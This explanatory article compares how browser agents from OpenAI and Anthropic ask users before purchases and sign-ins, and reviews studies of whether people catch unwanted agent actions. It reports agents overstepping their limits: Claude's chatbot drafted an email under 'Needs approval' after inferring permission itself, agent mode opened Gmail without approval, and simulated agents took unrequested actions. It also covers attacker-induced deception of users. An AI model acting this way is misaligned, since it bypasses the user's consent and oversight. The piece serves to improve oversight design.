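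The cloud browser could not have attempted this purchase when OpenAI introduced it. In July, OpenAI told users to use it only on public websites that required neither sign-in nor payment. OpenAI added sign-in support in August, and MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* covered the change the next day.

### From watching the agent to answering it later

OpenAI's earlier products sometimes required the user to watch. ChatGPT agent had a "watch mode" for certain sites, and the agent in Atlas paused on sensitive sites, such as bank sites, to make sure the user was watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. The cloud browser's help page doesn't mention such a requirement, and OpenAI advertises that users can leave the conversation, close the computer or turn off their phone while ChatGPT continues.

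The studies of live views found that people who watch an agent still miss a lot, so the old requirement may not have protected them well. But someone who returns to a waiting prompt has seen none of the earlier steps. Unless they open the live site, the prompt has to include everything they need to know about the purchase.

In the built-in browser, users see the same page as ChatGPT and can follow its work across several tabs, so they can notice the museum's ticked boxes. ChatGPT asks before it uses a new website unless the user has allowed that site or chosen a more permissive setting, and it may ask before saving a file. OpenAI's help page for this browser doesn't mention purchases, but the app may well ask before making one, since the cloud browser does.

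OpenAI also changed how users sign in. With ChatGPT agent, users took control of the remote browser and typed their password there, and OpenAI took no screenshots until users handed control back. The cloud browser instead shows a form with the website's address and a preview of the sign-in page. A separate model first checks the request for signs of phishing, an attempt to steal a password with a fake page. The password entered in the form then goes straight to the remote browser and is not given to the model that runs the task.

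This prompt is more specific than anything OpenAI describes for purchases. It identifies the recipient, lets the user inspect the live site before answering, and keeps the secret from the agent. A similar prompt for purchases would show the museum's address, a preview of the booking form and the values about to be submitted.

### Booking through Claude in Chrome

Users of Claude in Chrome choose among three permission modes. In "Manually approve", Claude pauses before each action and the user presses "Allow" or "Deny". If every action triggers a prompt, the museum booking would produce five, the last before "Continue". In "Automatically approve", Claude checks each action for safety and asks only when it judges that something needs approval. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the side panel starts in automatic mode and remembers the user's choice if they switch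 modes.

So a new user gets few prompts by default, but a purchase should still cause one. According to Anthropic's Chrome Web Store listing for the Claude extension, Claude will ask before certain irreversible or harmful actions, "like making a purchase". As with ChatGPT, the prompt depends on Claude recognising that the button buys something. If the prompt offers only "Allow" and "Deny", a user who notices the donation has to choose "Deny" and then explain what they want.

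Anthropic has changed how its more cautious mode works. In March 2026, when the mode was called "Ask before acting", the user approved a plan and Claude carried it out, asking again only before certain high-risk actions or anything outside the plan, according to a copy of Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude in Chrome*. By August, Anthropic had renamed the mode "Manually approve", and Claude asked before each action. For the museum donation, this means a prompt just before Claude submits it, but also four earlier prompts.

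In the store listing, Anthropic still invites users to review Claude's approach once and then let it run. Claude may still offer a plan in some form, or the listing may be out of date.

What people see also depends on their subscription, so two people following the same instructions could see different screens. In August, the side panel on Max and Team plans ran as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, and Anthropic was extending this to Pro plans. Enterprise customers kept the older panel until an administrator enabled the new one.

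Claude's users can also set permissions for individual sites. *Claude browser assistant FAQs*, by the security vendor Magic Mirror Security, describes a settings page where they can revoke a site's access or choose a default for it. Anthropic blocks some kinds of high-risk site, and administrators of Team and Enterprise plans can keep their own lists of allowed and blocked sites.

### When a model gives the approval

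Several of these products have a model check a step before it goes ahead. The checks cover different things:

| Check | What the model examines | What the user still decides |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's "Auto approve" for websites | The site's address | Only sites that seem unsafe |
| ChatGPT's sign-in check | The request and the place where the password will go | Every sign-in |
| ChatGPT's check on site tools | The tool and the information it would receive | Requests for information from outside the page |
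| Claude's "Automatically approve" | Each action's risk, and any hidden malicious instructions | Actions for which Claude stops |

The sign-in check adds the model's review to the user's own, so a mistake by the model leaves the user no worse off unless they trust the page more because it passed. In the other cases, a mistake by the model can stop a prompt from appearing. The argument for accepting this risk is that people who answer too many prompts stop reading them.

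None of these checks is certain to catch the donation. An address check would pass the museum's genuine address. Claude's check is for danger and hidden instructions, and a visible ticked box is neither. Anthropic notes that its check can use the latest screenshot, which would show the boxes if they were on the screen, but the model would also have to connect them with "nothing extra".

ChatGPT's check on site tools comes closest to what the museum booking needs. Site tools are functions that a website offers to ChatGPT, similar to those WebMCP proposes. Before each call, ChatGPT reviews the information involved and tries to prevent "actions that don't match your request", according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. If the museum offered a booking tool with the donation as a named input, ChatGPT could compare that input with the user's request.

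Automatic checks can also reduce the user's privacy. Anthropic can keep a copy of the screenshot in its record of the check, and a screenshot of a person's own browser might show a bank balance or a medical appointment.

### What an outside walkthrough found

The companies wrote all these descriptions themselves. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026, of which only ChatGPT's agent mode operated a browser. They set up each agent in a clean environment, looked through its menus, and granted it a few permissions, such as access to a Gmail account made for the test. They then gave it tasks under every available setting, revoked the permissions, and tried again.

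| Agent | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | It asked before every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | It had no permission settings, and it opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required. |
| Codex, OpenAI's desktop agent | It asked by default. Users could turn on a model reviewer, but only for every tool in the session at once. |
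| Claude, chatbot | It sometimes approved an action itself under "Needs approval". |
| Claude Cowork | It asked for access to a folder, but they found no way to revoke that access within the app. |

Michael and Roesner conclude that users had no opportunity to approve or deny what agent mode did, which seems to contradict OpenAI's inclusion of "user confirmations for high-impact actions" among the product's safeguards. They may partly disagree about who decides when the agent should ask. OpenAI described confirmations that the agent would request when it judged them necessary, whereas Michael and Roesner looked for rules that a user could set. They don't report a test purchase. In the study of manipulative websites, Operator, which OpenAI later merged into agent mode, did stop to ask about some tricks. The walkthrough is therefore good evidence that users couldn't make agent mode ask for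 confirmation, but weaker evidence that it never asked.

Claude's chatbot lets users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Researchers found that with "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking. In the browser's log, the request carried the setting `approvalRequired: false`. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

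An unwanted draft does little harm, because the user can delete it before anyone else reads it. It is worse that "Needs approval" didn't guarantee a prompt, and that the only stricter choice was to block the tool completely. Inferring permission from a request would also be risky for a purchase. Someone who asks for two museum tickets has agreed to buy tickets, but an agent could easily take that as permission for everything on the form. Michael and Roesner didn't test Claude in Chrome, so they don't show that it behaves this way.

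They also criticize the choice that companies give users, which is often between constant prompts and a model reviewer that the user can barely control. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research proposals, including CELLMATE, and found none that combined low user effort, formally defined rules, and enforcement by ordinary code. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, which most of the commercial agents allowed.

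### Whether later versions changed

OpenAI has replaced the browser product that Michael and Roesner tested. Its replacement, a cloud browser, has site permissions, a list of allowed and blocked sites, and a separate confirmation for consequential actions, so the complaint about missing settings no longer applies. But OpenAI said agent mode had confirmations too, so outsiders would need to repeat the walkthrough to find out whether the new ones appear when they should.

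There is no sign yet that Anthropic has changed "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner's paper doesn't mention a fix, even though it cites news articles that they read on 7 October, three months after their report to Anthropic.

According to Michael and Roesner's summary, *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) surveyed 18 web agents and found permissions that were too coarse and options for revoking them that were missing or deceptive. It also found that the system receives broader access than the user selects on the screen.

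A user who signs in to a museum's site through ChatGPT's cloud browser to make one booking may think they have allowed only that purchase. However, the agent stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears that site's data in the settings. The confirmation before payment should still protect them from an unwanted booking, but it may not stop a later task from reading their past orders.

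### How reliably the agents ask

To compare these products, a buyer would need to know how often each one asks before taking an action that requires approval. OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser doesn't give this rate. It is more likely to appear in a system card, a document in which a developer reports how it tested a model or product for risks. But the AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of 30 agents, found that only four had a system card specific to the agent. Twenty-five disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no testing by outsiders. The survey covers agents as of 2025, many of which don't operate a browser.

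A high rate alone would not make an agent a good choice. The developer would also need to report how often the agent interrupts harmless actions, because an agent that asks before every click would miss nothing. The rate also would not show whether the user learned about the donation, because an agent whose prompt read only "Continue?" could achieve a perfect score.

The result would also depend on which actions the testers decided to count. Many websites show a cookie banner asking permission to track the visitor. An agent has to get past the banner before it can work, and its developer may not class pressing "Accept all" as consequential. In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for consent that an agent gives on a user's behalf when the user has no real chance to notice or step in. They studied it by running browsing agents in real browsers on mock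 websites. The museum's newsletter is a similar case. A sign-up on its own involves no payment and is easy to cancel, so an agent that correctly followed its developer's rules might submit it without asking.

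## Testing whether users can tell a good action from a bad one

To find out whether customers correctly approve or refuse an agent's actions, a company has to show them a mix of actions, including some they should refuse, and count the mistakes. It can't learn this just by making the agent ask before every purchase.

### Setting up the test

For the museum agent, a test could run like this:

1. Recruit people without technical training.
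2. Write a request for each task and prepare two versions of the action. In the wanted version, the form contains two tickets for £38.00. In the unwanted version, it also contains the donation and the newsletter.
3. Show each person only one version of each task, since anyone who saw both could find the problem by comparing them.
4. Assign each person to one prompt design at random. Mix wanted and unwanted actions in random order, and don't tell people how many are unwanted.
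5. Record each decision and how long it took. Then ask how confident the person is and what they think the action will do.
6. Tell people how they did only after the last task.

To focus on non-experts, Yan (2026) excluded anyone who worked in the software industry from the study reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Hossain and colleagues tested the software behind their prompt with 36 matched pairs of harmless and harmful tasks, a method that also suits tests with people.

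The questions in step 5 can spoil the test. Someone who has to answer "Does this booking include a donation?" will look for donations in every later task. An open question, such as "What will happen if you approve this?", reveals less about what to look for, and the tester can save the specific questions for the end.

People also have little to lose in a simulation. Yan paid every participant $10, whatever they let the agent buy. A tester could instead give each person a small budget and let them keep what the agent doesn't waste.

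### Deciding which actions are bad

It can be hard to say which actions people should refuse. In Yan's study, 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve or refuse each action, 30 approved the call, but only seven approved a public post about their trip.

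Some of those 30 may not have noticed that the call was outside the task, but others may have been glad of it. If the tester counts every approval as a mistake, the unsafe approval rate will include people who got what they wanted. Yan therefore asked participants beforehand which kinds of action they would accept, and analysed those preferences separately from what the task required.

An explicit restriction in the request, such as "nothing extra", removes most of the doubt about whether an action is good or bad. It also makes the test easier than real life, because people don't usually list everything they don't want. A tester who wants vaguer requests could ask several outsiders to judge each action in advance and drop the actions they disagree about.

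### What each measure misses

| Measure | What the tester counts | How it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | Bad actions approved, out of all bad actions | Someone who refuses everything scores a perfect 0% |
| Legitimate approval rate | Good actions approved, out of all good actions | Someone who approves everything scores a perfect 100% |
| Comprehension | Correct answers about what the action will do | A person may know about the donation but forget that they ruled it out |
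| Time | Seconds from prompt to decision | A fast answer may come from a clear prompt or from not reading it |
| Confidence | How sure people are of each decision | People can be sure and wrong |

The two approval rates therefore have to appear together.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends also measuring mental effort, how well people intervene and how well they recover from errors. In the museum test, a good intervention would remove the donation and keep the tickets. A test that offers only "allow" and "refuse" can't measure this.

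Confidence matters because a person who feels unsure can look again. Testers often summarise it with the Brier score. They write each person's confidence as a number from 0 to 1 and compare it with 1 if the decision was right or 0 if it was wrong. They square the difference and average the results. For two decisions, each made with 90% confidence:

```
right decision: (0.9 - 1)² = 0.01
wrong decision: (0.9 - 0)² = 0.81
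```

The average is 0.41. A lower score is better, and someone who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, the score improved from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the stated consequence. The score improves when people are right more often, as well as when they get better at knowing when to doubt themselves. Participants were right 68.3% of the time with the short description and 80.8% of the time with the stated consequence. A person who was right equally often, and who always reported that percentage as their confidence, would score 0.216 in the first case and 0.155 in the second. Participants did only slightly better than this in either group. So if the researchers calculated the score in the usual way, which they don't spell out, most of the improvement came from better decisions, and people were still not much good at telling which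 of their own answers to distrust.

### When bad actions are rare

Half the actions in that study were unsafe. Suppose instead that an agent shows its user 1,000 prompts and only five of them are for unsafe actions. (The five is invented.) Applying the study's rates gives:

| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved, out of 5 | Good actions refused, out of 995 | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 2.8 | 83 | 4.5 hours |
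| Exact values | 2.2 | 100 | 6.5 hours |
| Full log | 1.6 | 124 | 10.7 hours |
| Stated consequence | 1.2 | 141 | 9.2 hours |

With the short description, people approved 55.0% of unsafe actions, or about 2.8 out of five. They refused 8.3% of the good actions, or 83 out of 995.

With the stated consequence, the user stops about 1.5 more unsafe actions than with the short description, but also refuses 58 more good ones and spends an extra 4.7 hours reading. That is roughly 38 good actions refused and three hours of reading for each extra unsafe action stopped. This is reasonable if the unsafe action would empty a bank account but far too much if it would add the user to a mailing list, which is a good argument for showing the long prompt only for high-risk actions.

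Overall accuracy is useless as a measure when unsafe actions are rare. In the study, accuracy was higher with the stated consequence (80.8%) than with the short description (68.3%). If only five in 1,000 actions were unsafe, it would be lower with the stated consequence (85.8%) than with the short description (91.4%). A user who approved everything without reading would be 99.5% accurate.

These figures are rough. The time estimate multiplies a median by 1,000, but a total depends on the mean, which a few very slow decisions can raise well above the median. Users would probably also get faster with practice.

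The approval rates might also be different if bad actions were rare. People who see a bad action in every second prompt have good reason to stay suspicious. With fewer bad actions, they might approve more of everything, refusing fewer good actions but letting more unsafe ones through. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger then, and they want future studies to vary the share of bad actions.

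A fully realistic test would require a very large number of decisions. Hossain and colleagues collected 120 decisions about unsafe actions for each prompt. If only one action in 200 were unsafe, collecting that many would take 24,000 decisions per prompt, or more than 220 hours of reading for the stated consequence alone. A smaller test could make half the actions unsafe for one group of users, a tenth for another and a fiftieth for a third. If users approve a larger share of the unsafe actions when those actions are rarer, the even split makes the prompt look safer than it is.

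### A test outside the software industry

Yan used such a test to compare three ways of making permission decisions. One group approved or refused all 18 actions. For the second group, a model had selected in advance which actions needed the user's approval. The third group set their own rules before the agent started, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

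| Arrangement | Unwanted actions that went ahead | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 40.3% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Model decides when to ask | 46.1% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| User's own rules | 60.4% | 10.9 | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules got the least protection. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from asking every time was still statistically significant, but the difference from the model was not.

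The rules themselves did little harm, because most of them deferred the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the agent asked for their approval later, and they usually gave it. Participants in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

It isn't clear why the participants who wrote rules approved so much. They may have assumed that any action they were asked to approve had already passed a check. The groups may also have differed from the start, since Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone. A rule such as "ask me before spending money" still leaves the user to decide when the agent asks. The standing permission suggested earlier for the museum, with its price limit and ban on donations, would let the user decide in advance.

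Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, even though one arrangement let through 50% more unwanted actions than another. A company that only asked its customers how much in control they felt would have missed this difference.

### Mistakes that people don't notice

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking it properly. Some had done so on purpose because the task didn't matter much, while others realised only afterwards. One became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

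The researchers then gave 36 people with some knowledge of Python six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it contained an error that the automatic checks exposed. In the other two, the code passed the checks but still contained an error. People fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which there were usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the error, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

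Most of them had checked something:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the other two errors without this kind of targeted check. The largest drop is between the first two rows, where people ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to check its own work. A museum customer could do the equivalent by confirming the date, the number of tickets and the site's address, but all three would be correct and the donation would still go through.

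A tester should therefore ask people what they checked and record whether they opened the part of the prompt that showed the donation. The layout may be at fault if they never opened it, and the wording may be if they read it and still approved. It also helps to ask people how thoroughly they checked, because participants rated their own checking as more thorough on tasks where they fixed the hidden error (4.14 versus 3.49 out of 5), while their confidence was much the same either way.

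The order of the tasks may matter too. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that alertness can fade after a single correct task. A test where half the actions are bad may therefore keep people alert, because they will usually have seen a bad action recently.

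People also fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first half and 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of the gain, but they had also seen their results between the halves, so a tester should not show results partway through. The percentages probably don't apply to browser agents, because a booking form is much shorter than a program and takes no special skill to read.

### How often people notice a deceptive agent

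An agent can also mislead its user because an attacker has tampered with what it reads, remembers or uses. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this with 303 people from Prolific, a service that recruits paid research participants. Each person did three tasks with an agent, and every task contained a deception. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

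| Warning that people saw | Deceptions noticed |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

Far fewer people could explain what was wrong. Li and colleagues put the share who correctly identified an attack at only 2.7%.

The alert helped most where people could easily check the agent's work. For a cover letter, it raised the share of people who noticed the problem from 6% to 40%. For travel plans, which take longer to check, the share rose only from 8% to 15%. An approval prompt that warns of a problem should therefore show the evidence beside the warning.

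Confidence was again a poor predictor of performance. Three-quarters of participants had said beforehand that they felt able to spot problems with AI, but confident participants noticed no more problems than the rest.

These figures don't include false alarms, because every task contained a deception. The paper also gives conflicting group sizes, with about 100 people per group in the method description but 183, 60 and 60 in the tables. This makes the differences between the warnings less certain than they look. Participants were working on a task with the agent, not deciding whether to approve an action, so 8.6% can't be compared with an unsafe approval rate.

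### Trying designs on simulated users first

Recruiting people to test every variation of a permission prompt would be slow. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to narrow the choice. One part of the software runs an agent with interchangeable permission designs. The other puts the agent through set scenarios, with a program answering the prompts in place of a user.

The researchers compared six designs in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user. No design was best in every case. Input from the user could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the effort of deciding, but designers also had to allow for tired users. Yan cites another finding from the same work, that a rule suited to one decision didn't always suit a later one. The paper will appear at a security conference in May 2027, according to the UW Security and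 Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*.

A simulated user can quickly show that a design produces far too many prompts, or none for a whole class of actions, but not whether a person would notice the words "£5.00 donation". It also has only the knowledge its makers give it. Brigham and colleagues describe an email whose sender asks the agent for details of a family reunion. The sender may or may not be a relative, and perhaps only the user knows. A real user would have that knowledge when answering the prompt, and could also be tired or impatient in ways a program can only imitate.

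### Who has taken part

Yan's participants come closest to ordinary consumers. They were US residents aged 18 to 90, recruited through a commercial testing service, who spent about 11 minutes on a scripted day. Hossain and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media, who may have been more interested in technology than most people. In *Are You Sure?*, 89% of participants had a degree and 39% worked in IT or technical jobs.

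Many of the other participants work with software. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), and Salerno and colleagues also studied software practitioners. The participants in the Magentic-UI trace studies worked at technology companies. Technical experience doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Are You Sure?*, technical professionals noticed slightly fewer deceptions than everyone else.

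These studies used interviews, surveys and set tasks, so they don't show how someone answers prompts about their own money after a month with an agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) comes closer to everyday use by analysing 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, actions ran under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. These reports show how approval fails in practice, but not how often, because they leave out sessions where nothing went wrong. It is also unclear how many of the users were ordinary consumers.

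The companies that run consumer agents are better placed to measure this. They could record how often users refuse a prompt, how quickly they answer, and how often they cancel a purchase soon afterwards. Those records would not show which approvals were mistakes. To identify mistaken approvals, a company could ask some users to agree to occasional test prompts, such as a booking with an unrequested donation, which the browser would never submit. Most prompts would still be real, so the test would measure users' attention during their own errands.
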